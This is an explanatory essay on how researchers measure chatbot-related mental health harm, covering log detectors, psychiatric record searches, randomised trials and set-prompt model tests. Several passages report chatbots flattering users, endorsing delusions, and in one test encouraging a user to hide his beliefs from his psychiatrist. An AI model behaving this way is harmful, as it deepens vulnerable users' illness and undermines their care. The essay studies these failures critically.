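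They also ran the detector on real conversations. It flagged 14.9 per cent of 6,237 chatbot replies in DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues built from volunteered logs of delusional spirals, and 1.5 per cent of replies in a random sample from WildChat, a broad collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. The language model alone flagged 0.4 per cent of the WildChat replies. The two-stage detector is supposed to flag a reply only if the language model agrees, so one of the two WildChat figures is probably wrong. With either figure, the behaviours were much more common in the delusional spirals.

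This provides a rough version of the comparison group that the original study of the logs lacked. It is still weak evidence that the behaviours cause harm, because the spirals involved different models and Moore and colleagues chose stretches of conversation for their harmful content. Akpinar and colleagues say that their results don't estimate how common the behaviours are in general use, and that it would take separate research to link these behaviours to users' later health.

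I think measuring behaviour is the right choice for a company that has only logs, since it doesn't require diagnosing people the company has never met. But the company could improve its score without making anyone safer. The researchers chose eight behaviours that they could recognise in a single reply, and plain agreement with a delusion is not among them. A chatbot could tell a frightened man that his suspicions are "CONFIRMED" without displaying any of the eight. Sharma and colleagues found that this kind of validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality.

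### Two searches of patients' notes

Clinical records have the opposite strengths. They contain diagnoses, histories and outcomes, but usually only a sentence or two about the chatbot.

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients treated by psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, they searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers read them all.

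They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases, the largest group. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in five the patient had used a chatbot to fixate on calories, which worsened an eating disorder. The same search also found 32 patients whom a register of harms would have omitted because they had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

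Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07 per cent. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is also 0.07 per cent, and Sharma and colleagues' figure for severe reality distortion is 0.076 per cent. The similarity is a coincidence, since the first figure is a share of psychiatric patients over almost three years, the second a share of ChatGPT users in a week, and the third a share of conversations with Claude.

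The second search, described in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, covered December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Researchers searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept only the 73 patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read these patients' notes and classed 28 as having "AI psychosis", a descriptive label rather than a diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent effect. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had talked to a chatbot. Counting every psychotic patient whose notes mention AI would therefore have given more than twice the number whom a chatbot seemed to have affected.

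The raters also recorded what part the AI had played, using four roles that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed. Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) explains them:

- A catalyst sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- An amplifier worsens symptoms that the person already had.
- A co-author develops a story with the user that encourages risky actions.
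- An object is what the delusion is about, as when someone believes the chatbot is a god.

*'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study, reports that the chatbot was an amplifier for 18 of the 28 patients and a catalyst for only three. Seventeen of the 28 (60.7 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode. Since 18 and 17 add up to 35, at least seven patients must have been in both the amplifier and first-episode groups. The raters evidently thought that these patients' first episodes had already begun when the chatbot made them worse. The 60.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that chatbots started most of these illnesses.

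Of the 17 patients whom AI had not apparently affected, only three were in a first episode. The comparison is useful because the records for both groups mention AI use. It suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. Clinicians may also ask more questions about a first episode than about a later one, and so be more likely to discover that a chatbot was involved.

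The researchers point out that most of the 28 cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This alone is weak evidence that GPT-4o was to blame, because more than half of the search period also falls after that date and ChatGPT had many more users by then.

### Why neither search gives a population rate

The 28 recorded cases are 0.013 per cent of the 215,712 mental health patients the Vanderbilt centre treated in the period. This rate covers only one medical centre and leaves out people who never sought treatment. Most of the patients probably did not have psychosis. If, for example, 5 per cent had it, the rate among those patients would be about 0.26 per cent.

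Calculating a rate of harm among chatbot users would also require the number of patients who use chatbots, which neither search provides. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates for clinical populations are largely absent. Surveys of other groups have found that roughly 25 to 50 per cent of respondents use chatbots for their mental health. If those percentages applied to the Danish patients, the 38 cases would come from 13,500 to 27,000 users, and the rate would be 0.14 to 0.28 per cent instead of 0.07 per cent.

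The number of cases is even less certain than the number of users. Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, according to Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania*. Danish clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Claude or Gemini. The study doesn't show whether the notes captured closer to one affected patient in ten, which would make the true number 380 (0.7 per cent of patients), or one in 100, which would make it 3,800 (7 per cent).

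Patients may also mention the chatbot but leave out the content of their conversations, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models. A clinician who knows only that a patient "uses ChatGPT a lot" can't tell whether it endorsed their delusions.

The Danish team found that entries about possible harm had clearly increased over time. Østergaard thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among staff. The total could still be too low, because clinicians can record a growing share of cases and still miss most of them. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* urges psychiatrists to ask about chatbots, and recording should continue to improve as more of them do. Counts from clinical notes will then probably rise even if chatbots become safer.

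Psychiatrists' impressions of how many cases they see also differ. Torous, who treats psychosis in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Vanderbilt clinicians searched the records because they had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. Both accounts could be accurate. The Vanderbilt team found 28 cases in 40 months, or fewer than one a month in a large medical centre, and a single psychiatrist could easily miss a trend of that size.

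The reason for the Vanderbilt search is a source of selection. Hospitals where nobody has noticed such patients have less reason to look for them, so published searches may come from places with more cases than usual. This would make the rate too high for hospitals in general, while poor recording makes it too low, and the two errors may not cancel out.

### Who controls the logs

A hospital can let its own researchers search its notes, but outsiders can study a chatbot's logs only if the company or its users agree. The company also decides what to look for in them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, down to the hour, in early 2023. In early 2025 its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. One of the first warnings came that March in emails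 from users who said the chatbot had revealed mysteries of the universe to them. The logs already contained such conversations, but the company didn't look for them until self-selected reports prompted it to.

OpenAI also knows which version of a model wrote each reply. When it withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it returned to a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, including the March version. The withdrawal of the April update within days therefore doesn't rule out flattery as a cause of the spirals that began that summer. Users saw the name GPT-4o throughout, so only the company can count how many spirals followed each version.

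Protecting users' privacy makes outside checks harder. Akpinar and colleagues suggest validating detectors on artificial or donated conversations, so that employees don't routinely read private ones, but warn that a detector's calibration may not carry over to real traffic. This is a serious problem for a rare condition, because analysts need to know the false alarm rate in real traffic, and somebody has to read flagged conversations to measure it. OpenAI has people who read disturbing messages, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes them as a tiny group that cannot keep up.

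Companies can still make their methods easier to check. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating criteria, so another company could apply the same test to its own chatbot. Outsiders can examine the criteria, but they can't confirm the rate of one in 1,300 without access to Claude's logs.

A company facing a lawsuit may also have the most complete record. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI responded that their complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. That may be true, but a company can also choose which parts of its logs to quote and which statistics to publish. A court order for the full record can settle a dispute about one user's conversations, but outside researchers would need to draw their own sample to check a claim about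 800 million users.

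## What controlled studies add

Logs and clinical notes cannot show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Controlled studies come closer because researchers set the conditions. In some, they randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare how the groups fare. In others, they send the same prepared messages to several models and rate the replies, without involving any users.

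Trials with people and tests of models support different steps in the argument from a report to a safety measure. Trials can show that a harm would have been absent or milder without the system. If the groups differ in only one feature of the chatbot, a trial can also show whether changing that feature would help. Model tests show whether a system can behave as a report describes, and whether a newer version behaves better. Neither design has yet shown how common severe cases are.

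### Trials with people

In a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

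The groups differed very little. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the voice groups ended 0.03 to 0.04 points below the text group, after adjustment for time spent chatting. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own. Loneliness fell a little across the whole sample, and so did contact with other people. Since every group used a chatbot, the season or the holidays, rather than the chatbot, could explain both changes.

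People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent. This finding most resembles the reports, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Somebody whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. A person in a delusional spiral can exceed that total in one night. Even the heaviest user in the study averaged under 28 minutes a day.

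Other trials have varied how much the chatbot flatters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time.

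They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and a flattering or more critical reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or more critical chatbot. After eight rounds of conversation, the flattered group rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers more highly.

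This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgment, because participants were randomly assigned to the flattering chatbot. But they reported their intentions immediately after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people.

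A British trial is the most relevant to Moore and colleagues' recommendation that chatbots stop claiming sentience and romantic interest. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences. The researchers enrolled 2,028 adults, who each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

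Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). But it raised people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points out of 100, and their belief that AI is conscious by 5 points. The trial shows that a design choice can push ordinary people's beliefs towards the most common delusion in Morrin and colleagues' reports. However, a 5-point shift is very far from a delusion, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious.

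In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, who also met more people in person. Their mood and wider wellbeing did not measurably change. Heavy daily users benefited no more than light ones, which is some evidence that the correlation Fang and colleagues found is not an effect of time spent with chatbots.

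This design comes closest of these to testing whether existing users would be better off without AI, but participants knew which group they were in, and most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. The gap in loneliness had widened to 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial, but 76 per cent of the 14-day group answered that survey, compared with only 66 per cent of the others, so dropout may have distorted the result.

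Not every comparison favours going without an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

### How many participants a rare harm requires

None of these trials could have detected an increase in psychosis or suicide. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

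people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people harmed in the two groups. The number 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance (its "power") of detecting a real difference. If a chatbot doubles a risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the trial needs about 235,000 people in each group.

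The table applies the formula to a doubling of several other risks. The psychosis and suicide rates are the ones used earlier to estimate how many cases would occur without AI.

| Outcome | Rate without the chatbot, per 100,000 | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A common complaint | 10,000 | 200 |
| First psychotic episode within a year | 26.6 | 88,000 |
| First psychotic episode within four weeks | 2.0 | 1.15 million |
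| Suicide within four weeks | 0.7 | 3.4 million |

Short trials need far more people than long ones because fewer people fall ill in a month than in a year. A four-week trial would need more than a thousand times as many participants as Fang and colleagues had.

A trial in which nobody falls ill also rules out less than one might expect. Fang and colleagues did not measure psychosis, but suppose that none of their 981 participants had developed it. The highest rate reasonably compatible with that result is the one at which 981 people would escape only 5 per cent of the time:

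(1 − p)⁹⁸¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3 per cent, or about 1 in 330

Among 900 million users, a rate of 1 in 330 would mean 2.7 million cases in four weeks.

Larger trials would still miss many cases if they excluded the people most at risk. Suppose one person in 100 is susceptible and a chatbot makes a tenth of them psychotic. A trial of 10,000 randomly chosen people would find about ten cases, but one that excluded everyone with a psychiatric history might find one or none. Researchers have good reason to exclude these people, since no ethics committee should approve assigning a patient with psychosis to months of nightly conversation with a chatbot that endorses delusions.

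Precautions during a trial have a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor quarrels to limit distress. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants throughout and gave them a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation. Participants used the button only for technical problems, which is mildly reassuring about the average participant but not about delusions, since people who have adopted a delusion have little reason to report harm.

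Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Fang and colleagues released their results in March 2025, a month before OpenAI's overly flattering update to GPT-4o and before ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier chats, so their trial cannot show the effect of either change. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026.

### "Trials found little average harm, so the reports are mistaken"

The trials do count against the claim that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes most people much lonelier or more depressed within a month. Fang and colleagues or Kirk and colleagues would probably have noticed an effect that large. But few of the people who report harm claim this. They describe severe effects on particular people, often after very long conversations.

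An average can barely change even when a few people are badly harmed. Suppose one user in 100 declined drastically, by three standard deviations, and nobody else changed. The average would move by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is within Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval. For ChatGPT, one user in 100 is 9 million people.

We can learn little about rare harm from the trials. If chatbots caused psychosis in one additional user in 10,000 each month, that would be 90,000 people a month among 900 million users. A trial of 981 people would still contain no such case about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent if chatbots caused none. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.91, so finding no cases should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

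Most of these trials also compare one chatbot with another. If every version harmed people equally, the groups would not differ at all.

### Tests with set prompts

Model tests cost much less than trials, and because they need no patients, researchers can use them to study replies that a trial could not ethically give to anyone. Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send. They matched each with a control message of similar length, structure and content but without the psychotic element. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

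In one pair, a woman suspects that a clone has replaced her husband, while in the control message a woman wants to confront her husband about a possible affair. ChatGPT offered to help the first woman "spot the clues", according to The Washington Times (2026). It gave the second a sympathetic and more grounded answer. Because the messages are otherwise so similar, the psychotic content is the most likely reason for the difference.

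The newspaper reports that ChatGPT was 26 times more likely to give a less appropriate reply to a psychotic message. The figures by version were 43 for the free version, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* instead gives 26 as the figure for the free version. These are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference when the outcome is common. If 5 per cent of control replies were less than fully appropriate, an odds ratio of 26 would imply 58 per cent for the psychotic messages, or under 12 times as many.

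According to JAMA Network's summary of the study, GPT-5 did better than the free version. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team saw no difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. That result doesn't contradict OpenAI's report of a large improvement, because OpenAI tested an update released after August and used different conversations.

A single message doesn't reproduce a spiral that lasts for weeks very well, so Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how models respond after a long conversation. One researcher chatted with an earlier version of GPT-5 while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The team then gave five models a new message from Lee, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. In some of these messages, he wanted to stop his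 medication, cut off his family or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist.

Human coders scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as endorsing the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
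| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation, while Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation grew. A test with single messages would therefore have understated both the danger of GPT-4o and the safety of the other two. However, the team tested only one scenario and usually collected one reply per message.

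For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used volunteered logs instead of an actor. Each model wrote its own reply to every user message in 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, appeared in 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies and about 70 per cent of those from one version of Grok 4.20, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original replies. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

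Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 also behaved more delusionally with longer histories, whereas Nicholls and colleagues found that its predecessor GPT-5.2 became safer. Lee's delusions grow more obvious as his conversation goes on, so a longer history also makes his illness easier to recognise, and real conversations may give fewer clear signs of illness.

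Both tests are also artificial because the earlier part of the conversation is fixed. If a new model answers a frightened user well, the user's next message in *DelusionEval* is still the one that followed the original, worse answer, so the test cannot show whether a better reply would have stopped the spiral.

The tested model may also differ from the product. Researchers usually reach models through a developer interface, which can lack the memory and hidden instructions of the consumer app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two because tests almost never use the ordinary chat interfaces where people have these conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that such missing features may be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in their test than in the original logs.

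### Scenarios taken from reported cases

Researchers use reports to decide what to test in controlled studies. Media accounts of psychosis among ChatGPT users prompted Shen and colleagues' study. Nicholls and colleagues based Lee on published case reports and advice from psychiatrists who had treated similar patients.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, went furthest in expanding a small set of cases. They collected 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. A language model summarised what the chatbot did in each case and what followed. It then wrote 120 variations of each case, with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. Four models produced 157,054 replies to these simulated users, and another model classified 37 per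 cent of the rated replies as making matters worse.

This is a sensible way to look for failures that nobody has reported yet. But all 2,160 scenarios were derived from 18 cases, so the large numbers add no evidence about how often such cases occur. The 37 per cent is a share of replies to fictional people whom the researchers had designed to be in trouble.

Tests based on reports also have the same selection effects as the reports, so sudden crises are more likely than slow dependence to become test scenarios. A model could then improve on every published test while a less visible problem grew. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points to such a gap in Nicholls and colleagues' test, where the main delusion is about a simulated world rather than the AI itself.

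Tests can make a particular report more credible. Suppose a woman says that GPT-4o encouraged her to hide her beliefs from her psychiatrist, but she has deleted the conversation. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did this and called the chat "a sanctuary". Her account describes something the model is known to do, so an investigator should start with higher odds that it is true. The test gives weaker support to a man's claim that the model simply told him to stop his medication, because GPT-4o advised Lee to consult his prescriber, although it also accepted Lee's idea that the drugs were hiding the truth from him.

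### From a bad answer to an injury

Bad behavior found in a test injures people only if real users send similar messages, the product answers them as it did in the test, and the answer leaves somebody worse off than they would otherwise have been. A bad test result alone doesn't show that these things have happened.

At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 per cent, about 700 in every million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model answers half of them badly, 350 people receive a bad answer. A test can estimate only the share of bad answers, and its estimate may be too high if the test messages are unusually difficult. Anywhere from none to all of the 350 people could be injured by the answers.

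Nicholls and colleagues' results show that test scores and reports can diverge widely. Grok had the worst risk score, but they note that it has hardly featured in reports of delusions. It may have fewer vulnerable users, or journalists may pay more attention to ChatGPT. They tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, but reports remained rare until about a year later, after OpenAI had made the model more flattering. Publicity may also explain part of the rise in reports.

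*DelusionEval* covers only some kinds of harm, so Moore and colleagues warn against treating strong results on it as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

The trials on flattery show that an agreeable chatbot can change what people believe about a quarrel or about AI, which makes it more plausible that a chatbot's replies can harm someone. They do not show that it can make someone psychotic. Measuring that would take hundreds of thousands of people, and only the companies could easily include so many, by running experiments on their own platforms.

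## Combining reports with logs, records and studies

Two sources together provide stronger evidence than either alone if their errors have different causes. Relatives who write to a support group tend to describe severe cases, hospital notes leave out people who never sought treatment, and a laboratory test of a chatbot involves no patients. If all three suggest the same behaviour in the same model, a single bias is unlikely to explain the agreement.

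Agreement between chat logs and victim reports is much weaker evidence when both come through the same organisation. Most of the people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied came through the Human Line Project, which also collected the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, is a co-author of Morrin's paper. The logs and reports therefore can't show that cases outside the project are similar.

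### Estimating what two lists both missed

Statisticians can sometimes use two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. The method, called capture–recapture, comes from ecologists who wanted to count wild animals. Suppose a support group lists 40 affected people in a city, a hospital lists 30, and 12 people are on both lists. The support group has therefore found 12 of the hospital's 30 patients, or 40 per cent. If it has also found 40 per cent of everyone affected, there are 100 affected people in the city:

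total = first list × second list / people on both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The lists name 58 different people between them, so about 42 are missing from both. For short lists, researchers often use a slightly adjusted formula, which gives 97 here:

total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) / (people on both + 1) − 1

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the adjusted formula, sets out four assumptions. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match the same person across the lists, neither list may rely on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

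Chatbot cases fit none of these assumptions well. If the true total is 200, independent lists of 40 and 30 people would share about six. If the same newspaper stories put another six on both lists, the overlap doubles to 12 and the estimate falls from 200 to 100. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in hospital data, where the doctors who code a diagnosis often notify the other registers too. It recommends using at least three sources, because researchers can't tell from two lists alone how far they depend on each other.

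Failed matches raise the estimate. If researchers recognise only six of the 12 people who are on both lists, they will calculate a total of 200 instead of 100. This could easily happen with the Human Line Project's reports, because the project removes identifying details before sharing them. People who hide their delusions from everyone appear on neither list, so the estimate would be the same whether there were none of them or 500.

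The public incident databases are poorly suited to this method. As Mengesha and colleagues note, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both aggregate news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two databases with a third, AIAAIC, and removed duplicates to arrive at 9,001 incidents, partly by joining records that cite the same article. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but overlap that comes from shared articles makes the estimate too low. The paper also kept records separate when in doubt, which leaves some duplicates and would make the estimate too high.

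*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) combines aviation accident records from 128 sources. Its designers planned to estimate how many accidents were missing by comparing the corpus with two global compilations, but they abandoned the estimate because the corpus already included both. The comparison would have measured "a subset of the corpus against itself". A more elaborate statistical model can allow for lists that influence each other, but it could not have made the compilations independent of a corpus that contained them.

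The method can work when researchers have several kinds of source and model the links between them. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, estimated how many deaths at sea are missing from the Missing Migrants Project's records. They grouped the project's sources into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model allows for dependence between sources, such as journalists working from government press releases, and for the tendency of larger disasters to attract more reports.

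The project had recorded 25,712 deaths between 2014 and 2025. Zens and Sigman estimate the true number at between 31,922 and 41,413, so the records probably contain 62 to 81 per cent of the deaths. The estimate depends on one team's notes of which sources reported each incident. If the team found a shipwreck through the UN and didn't record that a newspaper had also covered it, the data would understate the overlap between sources.

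For chatbots, hospital records, volunteered reports and company logs could serve as the separate lists. Researchers would need permission to match people across them, and nobody has done this yet. They would also have to check whether being on one list makes a person more or less likely to be on another. For example, a psychiatrist might refer patients to the support group, while a patient who already has good care might see no reason to contact it.

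### Asking people about their friends

A survey of a defined population avoids some of these difficulties, because the researchers decide whom to ask and can count the people who had nothing to report. Asking people about themselves works badly for delusions, since someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious is unlikely to call the belief a symptom. Asking them about friends and relatives avoids this problem and covers far more people per respondent.

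The blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers about AI psychosis in August 2025. To avoid attracting people with a special interest in the subject, the invitation in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 395* asked readers to decide whether to take the survey before they learned its subject. The main question was whether anyone "close to you" had shown signs of AI psychosis, with "close" defined as the reader, family, co-workers and 100 closest friends. The blog's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports that 1.7 per cent of the 4,156 respondents said yes and 98.1 per cent said no. Respondents described 77 cases.

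Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 50 relatives and co-workers, and therefore about 150 close contacts in all:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, and 77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. He also classified the 60 cases that were described clearly enough and did seem to involve psychosis or odd beliefs. Nineteen people had already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 had other major risk factors, such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but remained mostly normal. Only six had become fully psychotic without the respondent mentioning any earlier sign of trouble. Since these six were a tenth of the 60, he estimated the rate of such cases at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

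Alexander tested the assumption of 150 contacts by asking the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3 per cent for twins and 1.2 per cent for Michaels, against true American rates of about 0.4 and 1.3 per cent. This is a good check on the number of contacts but a weaker one on the number of cases, because people know their colleagues' names but usually don't know whether they have delusions. If friends noticed only a quarter of cases, the broad rate would be about 1 in 2,000.

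The lower figure also rests on only six cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 280,000. It does not measure harm caused by chatbots. At the pooled rate that Jongsma and colleagues found, about 166 people in a group of 623,400 would have a first psychotic episode in a year anyway. If 4 per cent of them happened to talk to a chatbot about their delusions, and a friend noticed, that would account for all six cases.

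Readers of a blog that often discusses AI are also an unusual sample. Alexander notes that they are keener on AI than the public but richer, better educated and more familiar with how it works, so their rate could be higher or lower than the public's. He offers the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems fair.

The wording of the question can matter more than the sample. In *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 13.7 per cent of respondents said they had seen AI have "reality-distorting effects" on a close friend or partner. If each respondent has about five close friends and partners, that is roughly 1 in 36 of those people, more than 200 times Alexander's rate. The survey's international sample can hardly explain so large a gap. "Reality-distorting effects" can describe a friend who trusts ChatGPT's medical advice too much, which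 few people would call psychosis. A survey about psychosis should therefore ask about specific events, such as a hospital admission, which a relative can recognise without interpreting a label.

### The most that missing cases could change

People who don't answer also add uncertainty to the results of a survey or study. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 heavy chatbot users whether they had a delusional episode in the past year. Of the 700 who reply, 14 (2 per cent) say yes. Any number of the other 300 could also have had one, so the true number of cases is between 14 and 314, or 1.4 to 31.4 per cent of the group.

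The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, which assume nothing about the missing people. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest applying them to incident databases. But a database doesn't list the people who could have reported to it. For the 185 reports in Morrin and colleagues' study, the bounds would run from 185 people, if every report is accurate, to every chatbot user in the world.

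Bounds become useful when researchers add an assumption that readers can judge. In the survey of 1,000 users, they might assume that people who didn't reply were at most five times as likely to have been ill as those who did. Then there are at most 30 cases among the 300 who didn't reply, and the upper bound falls from 31.4 to 4.4 per cent. A reader who thinks a factor of five is too optimistic can use ten instead, which gives an upper bound of 7.4 per cent.

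Hidden confounding remains a problem even if everybody answers. A confounder, such as severe loneliness, makes people more likely both to use a chatbot heavily and to become ill. If psychosis is twice as common among heavy users as among light users, the chatbot may be responsible, or an unmeasured confounder may explain the difference.

The E-value shows how strong such a confounder would have to be. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* credits it to VanderWeele and Ding and gives the formula, in which RR is the risk ratio (the risk among heavy users divided by the risk among light users):

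E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.4. Loneliness could explain the entire difference if it were 3.4 times as common among heavy users and multiplied the risk of psychosis by 3.4. If either association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The E-value is less decisive than its name suggests. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends that researchers also calculate it for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the interval around the risk ratio of 2 begins at 1.2, a confounder of strength 1.7 would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect. The paper also recommends that researchers name the confounders they have in mind and compare them with what earlier studies found.

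That comparison is important for psychosis, because some risk factors are extremely strong. The general rule behind the E-value is that a confounder can explain a risk ratio of at most:

a × b / (a + b − 1)

Here the confounder is a times as common among heavy users as among others, and it multiplies the risk of illness by b. Suppose an existing psychotic illness makes an episode 50 times as likely. It could account for the entire doubling if it were only about 2.04 times as common among heavy users. People prone to psychosis may well be twice as likely as others to use chatbots heavily, so an E-value of 3.4 would do little to rule out confounding in a study that hadn't recorded earlier illness.

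An E-value also can't deal with reverse causation, in which a developing illness leads people to chat for longer.

### Comparing patients with similar users

A case-control study of a rare harm needs far fewer people than a trial, because researchers start with people who have already been harmed and look back at what happened to them beforehand. Doctors have long studied rare diseases this way.

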